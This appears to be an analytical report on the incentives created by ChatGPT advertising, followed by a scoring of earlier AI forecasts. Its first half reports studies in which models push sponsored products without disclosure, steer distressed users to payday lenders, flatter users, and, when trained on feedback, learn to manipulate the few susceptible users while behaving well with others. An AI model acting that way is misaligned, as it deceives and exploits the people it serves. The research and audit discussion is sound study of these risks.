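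In another test, the customer had already chosen a flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models still suggested the sponsored flight. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time, though they did not lie about either flight. Telling a model to put customers first did not reliably help. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

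A wary user can get fewer sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. When the user asked for a table first, the rate at which the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the rate for the OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero. A table is little help, though, if the product itself is harmful. When the researchers told models to promote payday lenders, the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000 replies to a user in financial distress, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

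*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how such instructions affect people. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

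| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

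The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference. One reason may be that the chatbots worked largely by making the alternatives sound less appealing. They added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and people can't learn that from a label on the sponsored book.

Persuasion increased choices of sponsored books over random choice by about six times as much as listing them first did. An advertiser that paid by results could therefore pay about six times as much for persuasion, which gives a company that now keeps ads below its answers a financial reason to use it. But books are cheap, and people may be more careful when choosing a laptop or a loan.

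Participants in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people, also had trouble recognising ads that a chatbot had included in its answers. About half noticed no ads even when the chatbot disclosed them.

None of these experiments shows that OpenAI biases ChatGPT. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) that ads would not influence answers and would always be separate from them. The outside evidence so far is consistent with that promise. Lurie and colleagues collected 3,602 ads with 91 simulated accounts and found them clearly separated from the answers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that in 96% of ad placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source.

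A subtler bias, such as describing an advertiser's rival less warmly, would not show up in citations. It would also matter more in ChatGPT than in some other chatbots. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini.

Separating ads from answers does not stop others from putting ads in what a model reads. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines outside tools that place ads in the results they return to AI agents.

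### More time in conversation

A longer conversation has room for more ads, but every answer costs money. In the earlier example, an answer cost 0.3 cents and one answer in ten carried an ad worth 2.5 cents, so each extra answer lost the company 0.05 cents. If one answer in five carried an ad, each extra answer would earn 0.2 cents, and the company would gain by keeping people talking. OpenAI could acquire this incentive just by selling more ads.

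Flattery is one way to keep people talking, and a company can produce it by accident. In April 2025, ten months before ChatGPT carried ads, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model far too flattering. OpenAI said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other rewards that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in its trials liked it.

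Suppose 60% of users approve when a chatbot points out the flaws in their business plan, and 75% approve when it praises the plan. Training the chatbot on approval will favour praise. If the business fails a year later, nobody goes back to change the rating.

Such training can also teach a model to manipulate people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

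Warning labels do little to protect users from a chatbot's flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, tested three labels on a flattering chatbot. The two that mentioned flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but did not reduce its influence on them.

Other business models reward heavy use too. Someone who uses a chatbot every day is more likely to renew a subscription, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage fees. But businesses that pay by the token monitor their spending, whereas free users pay nothing for a longer chat and so have less reason to cut it short.

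OpenAI promises not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and said after the GPT-4o episode that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release. Outsiders can check the release commitment more easily, because they can test a released model for flattery. The promise about time spent depends on how OpenAI's staff judge their own experiments.

### More personal data

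Advertisers pay more for ads that match what a user wants. If an advertiser pays $3 a click and 0.5% of viewers click, OpenAI earns $15 per thousand views. If ChatGPT can use its memory of past conversations to raise the click rate to 1%, OpenAI earns $30. OpenAI therefore gains by remembering more about its users and using more of what it remembers.

OpenAI has expanded the data it uses for ads. In January, it planned to choose them based on "your current conversation". By the time it described the test that began in February, it had added past chats and past interactions with ads. It added customer lists in August.

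The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day the test began, after two years of helping to shape how the company built and priced its models (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*). She warned that users had created an unprecedented "archive of human candor", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. They had told ChatGPT about medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and she thought using this archive for advertising could lead to manipulation.

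Lurie and colleagues found that ChatGPT showed more ads to simulated accounts from poorer neighbourhoods. Each extra $1,000 of median household income lowered the odds of seeing an ad by 2%, so an extra $20,000 lowered them by about a third. The researchers could not explain why. Advertisers may have targeted poorer people, or the accounts' conversations may have differed.

OpenAI's main safeguards are its privacy settings and its rule against showing conversations to advertisers. But OpenAI can still use past chats to sell ads when personalisation is on. Avoiding ads also doesn't keep all data away from advertising companies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research that found ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity share some user data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics.

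### Effort spent on topics that sell

An AI company has limited engineers and chips, and advertising affects which improvements make money. Suppose a team can improve either holiday planning for 10 million free users or homework help for 30 million. Better holiday planning would bring in an extra $1 of advertising revenue per user, and better homework help would bring in nothing. If the company considered only advertising revenue, it would improve holiday planning, although better homework help would benefit three times as many people.

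There is little evidence for this effect, because companies do not publish how they divide their staff between topics. OpenAI has built shopping features, ads for people waiting for an image, and Sponsored Agents, but it has also kept improving its models at mathematics and coding, which attract few advertisers.

Advertisers could also gain influence over particular topics. In SE Ranking's data, the grocery service Hungryroot placed 80% of the food and drink ads and Booking.com placed 63% of the travel ads. If Booking.com withdrew its ads because it disliked ChatGPT's travel advice, OpenAI could lose most of its ad income from travel.

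An awkward side effect of the ban on ads near sensitive topics is that better answers about mental health bring in no advertising money. Subscriptions can pay for such work if subscribers value it. Companies could also publish quality scores by topic, so that outsiders would notice if some topics were falling behind. Anthropic runs no ads but has a similar bias, since businesses pay it so much for coding that it has a strong incentive to put coding first.

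### OpenAI's case for ads and Anthropic's case against them

OpenAI's best argument for ads is that they pay for wider access. Alongside its advertising plans, the company extended its $8-a-month Go plan, which it had launched in 171 countries since August 2025, to the United States and everywhere else ChatGPT is available. It said ads would let people on the free and Go plans use ChatGPT with fewer limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people" and that OpenAI needed to reach billions who can't afford subscriptions, according to eWeek's *The Ads Are Here*. About two years earlier, he had called ads a "last resort", according to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*.

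The argument is strong for people who cannot pay, but it justifies having ads, not every way of choosing or labelling them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Hitzig accepts that models are expensive to run and that ads are not bad in themselves, but doubts that OpenAI will keep its promises. She thinks the real question is how to avoid both excluding people and manipulating them.

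Anthropic announced on 4 February that Claude would stay free of ads. It had analysed conversations with Claude and found that a significant share were sensitive or deeply personal, according to *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free*. It also argued that advertising would reward a company for holding users' attention instead of helping them. *Claude is a space to think* (2026) summarises Anthropic's example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can look for the cause, which might be stress or a bad habit, while one with ads also has a reason to look for something to sell.

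These are good reasons, but Anthropic also gains commercially from giving them. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials against chatbot ads, which had titles such as "Betrayal" and "Deception". Refusing ads also costs Anthropic little. According to its post *Claude is a space to think*, it widens access in other ways, through training for teachers in more than 60 countries, discounts for charities and possibly cheaper subscriptions. In the same post, Anthropic allows that it may change its mind about ads and promises only to be open about its reasons.

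### Whether OpenAI's promises have held

OpenAI promised that ads would always be clearly labelled, which anyone can check by looking at them. Adthena's *ChatGPT Ads are live* (2026), an early guide for marketers, describes the ads as branded cards with a "Sponsored by" label. MediaPost's *Marketers starting to identify first ChatGPT ads* also reported a "Sponsored" label and a prominent logo. By October the label was less prominent. A spokesperson told AdExchanger that "people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad", but AdExchanger thought the newest format required users to be more discerning.

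The ad label became weaker while advertising revenue was running far below OpenAI's target for the year. We would expect this if revenue pressure weakens a company's commitment to its promises, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI changed the design to win more clicks. OpenAI could partly settle the question by showing the old and new designs to random groups of users and publishing how many in each group recognised the ad.

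In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the ads. These figures predate the October design. A low dismissal rate is also ambiguous, because people do not dismiss an ad they mistake for part of the answer.

OpenAI's promise about sensitive topics is harder to judge. SE Ranking tested more than 50,000 commercial prompts and found ads on 29% of those about healthcare in ChatGPT, compared with under 3% in Google's AI Mode, according to Search Engine Land's *Study*. OpenAI said in January that ads could not appear near topics like "health", but its current help page has a narrower rule, which bars them near conversations about personal health. Someone can ask for the best electric toothbrush without revealing an illness, so many of these ads may comply with the newer wording.

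| Promise in January 2026 | What outsiders can see by early December |
|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | No evidence of a breach, but a subtle bias would be hard to detect |
| Ads are separate and clearly labelled | Still separate, but with a weaker label |
| Advertisers cannot see conversations | Kept, except that they can read chats with their own Sponsored Agents |
| Users can always avoid ads | Kept, but they must pay more or accept a more limited free plan |
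| No ads near health, mental health or politics | Doubtful for health |
| No optimising for time spent | Outsiders cannot tell |

### Rules on disclosure

American law already covers the crudest kind of bias. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive advertising, which, as Wu and colleagues explain, includes presenting a ranking as objective without disclosing that companies paid for their places in it. A chatbot that secretly recommended sponsors could break this rule even if everything it said about their products were true. The European Union has a similar law against unfair commercial practices.

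Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether telling people this protects them from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its purpose, support rose by only 6.3 points.

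The experiment was about politics, so the effect on shopping may be different. In Salvi and colleagues' study, a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely reduced persuasion, but neither disclosed the chatbot's instructions. Sponsored Agents would be a natural place to try such a disclosure. A furniture company's agent could open with a notice that it works for the company and will recommend only its products.

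### What an audit would need

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot check whether OpenAI has adjusted an answer to favour a product. Independent auditors in Europe may soon be able to. Because ChatGPT is designated a very large search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI must assess the risks it creates, undergo an independent audit every year and give researchers access to data. But *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) notes that audits under the Act have relied mostly on methods from financial reporting and IT controls. These methods are better at showing whether a company followed its procedures than what its users saw.

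Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show why testing the answers themselves is difficult. They put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each, through both the public websites and the interfaces for software developers. When they repeated a question on ChatGPT's website, two answers shared an average of only 18% of all the products they named, though inconsistent product names made the overlap look smaller than it was. ChatGPT's website and its developer interface shared only 12% of the websites they cited. An auditor who used only the developer interface, which is easier to automate, would therefore not be testing what shoppers see.

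Because the answers vary so much, detecting a small bias takes many tests. Suppose ChatGPT normally recommends a certain brand in 20% of its answers, and advertising raises this to 25%. An auditor would need about 1,100 answers from accounts with ads and 1,100 from accounts without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor would need more if advertising also affected the answers given to accounts without ads, because the comparison would then understate the bias.

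The software that grades the answers can also give misleading results. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the grading model ran out of space before giving a verdict. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, while the original study implied about 65%. Auditors should therefore publish their code as well as their results.

Salvi and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims, and that independent auditors inspect system prompts. Auditors would also need to see the rewards OpenAI uses in training and the metrics it uses to judge new features, because they cannot tell from ChatGPT's answers alone whether OpenAI set out to keep people talking.

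## How earlier forecasts fared

The best guide to how far to trust forecasts for 2027 is how similar forecasts did in 2025 and 2026. They were fairly close on capability and usually too low on revenue, and many of the market forecasts were too vague to score.

### Capability

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, publishes numerical predictions and later points out her own mistakes. In December 2024 she entered a survey that asked for forecasts of AI progress over the next year. Her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark, but she still came third of 421 entrants, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The table shows the median forecast of all entrants.

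| Benchmark | Kind of task | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Most of the entrants were fairly new to AI work, and half of the group expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later predicted the benchmark results about equally well. A panel of experts did worse at predicting results on a hard programming test. Their median forecast for the best score in 2026 was 14%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded soon after the survey closed that this was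 much too low.

In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise 15 points to 169 by the end of the year, in line with the recent trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so her forecast was at least five points too low.

Cotra's median forecast for METR's time horizon, at 50% success, was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she thought this was much too cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and had solved 14 of the test's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. She now guessed more than 100 hours, but doubted that METR could measure a time horizon that long.

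That doubt was reasonable. Claude Mythos reached a time horizon of 16 hours in May, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that higher figures were unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months, it would be about 54 hours by December. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

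Scores on the new tasks may not show whether the forecast was right either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in estimating how long people take to do the tasks could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then be anything from 7 to 37 hours, which includes Cotra's 24. The speed of doubling is much more certain, as it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

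Cotra also listed five things that AI probably would not be able to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. That prediction therefore looks wrong, although Alpöge's involvement makes it debatable whether the work was done "from scratch". The other four include organising a wedding for 100 guests and playing a complex new video game as well as a top player. Cotra planned to settle unclear cases by asking friends who know the models well, so outsiders may not be able to check her score.

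She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. OpenAI had not reached this point by October. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes people as still central to the work. Missing the threshold this year would not show that 10% was too high, since an event with a 10% chance usually does not happen.

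### Revenue

Cotra's worst forecast for 2025 was that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $17 billion that December. The survey's organisers put the actual figure at about $30.5 billion. The survey's median forecast was $16 billion, so even people who expected rapid progress underestimated revenue by almost half.

Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was revenue of $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and the same chance of more than $300 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $105 billion by August. Their latest figures, $50 billion for OpenAI in November and $81 billion for Anthropic in October, add up to $131 billion without xAI. The forecast can't be settled until the year ends, but the two companies' combined revenue would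 have to fall by 16% to come down to $110 billion. Cotra's median was probably too low, though revenue is well within her range.

Others also underestimated the laboratories. In The Verge Today's *Cerebral Valley conference AI anonymous survey*, more than 300 people at an AI industry conference gave a median forecast of $30 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2026, a level OpenAI easily passed. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Timothy B. Lee gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both reach their revenue goals for the year.

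Lee will almost certainly be right. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for revenue to grow about 2.2 times and Anthropic for four times or less. Based on their 2025 revenue, those budgets come to about $29 billion for OpenAI and at most $18 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI booked $22.4 billion in the same period, going by the quarterly figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). It needs less than $7 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its budgeted figure, and it booked $10 billion in the third.

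OpenAI's own later forecast was too high. In October it expected annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026). That revenue would now have to grow by 40% in December to reach the target.

### Data centres and business spending

David Cahn of Sequoia predicted that 2026 would be a "Year of Delays" for data centres because suppliers had not expanded fast enough. The chipmaker TSMC, for example, had raised its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10%. Cahn told readers to watch for cloud companies storing new chips because they had nowhere to install them. Microsoft's late deliveries in the autumn fit his forecast, but they are not the sign he described.

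Cahn also expected delays to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought Silicon Valley had come to expect it in the 2030s at the earliest, and that this view would spread in 2026. Instead, many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic. AI's growing use in research could explain about 80% of that acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

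He was right that adoption would keep rising. He predicted that people would start talking about start-ups that go from nothing to $1 billion in revenue. Claude Code reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but it belongs to one of the largest laboratories, not a start-up.

Understanding AI predicted that the big technology companies would spend more than $500 billion on capex in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had passed that by the end of September. Understanding AI also wrongly predicted that spending would grow less than in 2025. The four companies' spending rose by about 65% in 2025 and should rise by about 90% in 2026.

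The research firm Forrester predicted in *Predictions 2026* that businesses would delay 25% of their planned AI spending until 2027. It reasoned that finance chiefs would get involved in more purchases because only 15% of AI decision-makers had seen AI raise their organisation's operating earnings in the past year. Cloud companies' fast growth makes widespread delay look unlikely but does not rule it out. A company that spent $1 million in 2025, planned $4 million for 2026 and put off a quarter of that would still have tripled its spending. Scoring the forecast would require businesses' original budgets as well as their actual spending.

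### Share prices and valuations

Transformer predicted both that the bubble would deflate and that AI labs' valuations would soar. The table scores its January list, leaving out a joke about Sam Altman and a prediction about pop songs.

| Prediction | By early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The bubble deflates or pops (Jackson) | Chip shares 35% below their peak but up 32% for the year | Partly right |
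| A crash does damage well beyond AI (Jackson) | S&P 500 up almost 7% for the year | Not so far |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations soar (Hashim) | About $1.25 trillion and $1.66 trillion | Right |
| Talk of an AI slowdown ends (Hashim) | Many forecasters now expect faster progress | Mostly right |
| Democrats campaign against AI (Ford) | Data centres became a campaign issue | Largely right |
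| The AI industry's election fund does worse than it hopes (Hashim) | Nobody outside knows what it hoped for | Too vague |
| World models, which represent how their surroundings behave, "will be a thing" (Jackson) | No test given | Too vague |
| Anthropic misses its date for "powerful AI" (Hashim) | The date runs into early 2027 | Unsettled |

The first and third predictions both came partly true, although they look contradictory, because investors lost enthusiasm for suppliers while still paying more for the laboratories. Jackson's main worry was that OpenAI's valuation was about 40 times its revenue. That multiple has since fallen to about 25 because revenue grew faster than the valuation, which rose by half.

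Gary Marcus graded his own 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 and counted 16 as correct. Some of his verdicts, such as that the economics of AI "look dubious", are matters of opinion. For 2026, he predicted that people would remember 2025 as "the year of the peak bubble". Prices do not support this so far, since chip shares doubled in the first half of 2026 and the Nasdaq set its record in October. But he added that valuations might rise before they fell, so almost no price in 2026 could have proved him wrong. He was right that AI would become an issue in the midterm elections. He also singled out the "Oracle craze" of September 2025, and Oracle's shares have fallen by about 60%.

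Many investors and company founders made forecasts that nobody can score. One example in *Crystal Ball* (Garfinkle, 2026) was that "The AI bubble debate will rage on." John Kim, chief executive of Sendbird, said that the bubble would burst when short-term investors left, but he did not say when that would be.

### Baselines, definitions and dates

Roughly half of the error in Cotra's $17 billion revenue forecast came from an outdated baseline, and the rest came from underestimating growth. The survey gave entrants a starting figure of about $4.5 billion to $4.7 billion for combined revenue, but part of it dated from August 2024, and the December figure was about $6.4 billion. Her forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of about 3.8, which would have given about $24 billion from the correct baseline, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

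A similar slip may have affected her forecast for 2026. She described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase from $30.5 billion, but it is 3.6 times that amount. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion.

Unclear definitions are the biggest problem for capability forecasts. A model's time horizon depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that the horizon was around 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks; its author had expected about four times. On OpenAI's research work, agents still fail slightly more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Forecasters can therefore agree on "a horizon of 24 hours" while expecting very different capabilities. METR's scores can also change after a forecast. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had raised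 recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

Even an accurate benchmark forecast may be a poor guide to how well models do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index.

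In June 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 97% chance that Jensen Huang would be "continuously" chief executive of Nvidia until the end of the year. Huang resigned in November and returned within a week, so the word "continuously" made the forecast wrong even though he has the job again.

Predicting a crash is also much easier than profiting from it. An investor who read Jackson's warning in January and sold $100 of chip shares would have been right that a fall was coming. But those shares were worth about $200 at their June peak and $132 on 4 December, so buying them back after the fall would have cost 32% more than the investor sold them for.

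Technology forecasts can also get dates wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development within a few years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, found early in 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, two years of progress in the scenario would take just over three.

### Forecasts for 2027

Numerical forecasts for 2027 cover revenue and capability better than they cover a crash. The table gives the terms of each question.

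| Forecasters | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, June 2026 | Will OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027? | 55% yes |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | When will a model succeed 80% of the time at METR's software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more? | Median 2028 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2030 |
| General public, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2037 |

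*What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, specified "annualized revenues". The 2027 question is less precise, but its natural reading is revenue booked over the whole year. Anthropic would then need to average about $8.3 billion a month, 23% more than in October 2026, and OpenAI would have to double its present rate. The 55% forecast is six months old and now looks low, unless Anthropic's growth slows as sharply as the company has warned it might. If annualised revenue counted instead, Anthropic would need only one month at about $8.3 billion.

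The other three forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Their median was 2028, so a typical superforecaster gave no more than an even chance that a model would reach this level by the end of 2027. They also expected the horizon at 80% success to be about 3.5 hours at the end of 2026. If it kept doubling every four months from there, it would reach eight hours by the middle of 2027, so they either expected progress to slow or left a wide margin for error.

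Some forecasters expect far more. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that superintelligence will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures Project thinks it is more likely than not. Scoring these forecasts will be difficult unless the forecasters first agree on a test. Cotra's definition is exact, but a company is unlikely to test it by dismissing all its researchers.
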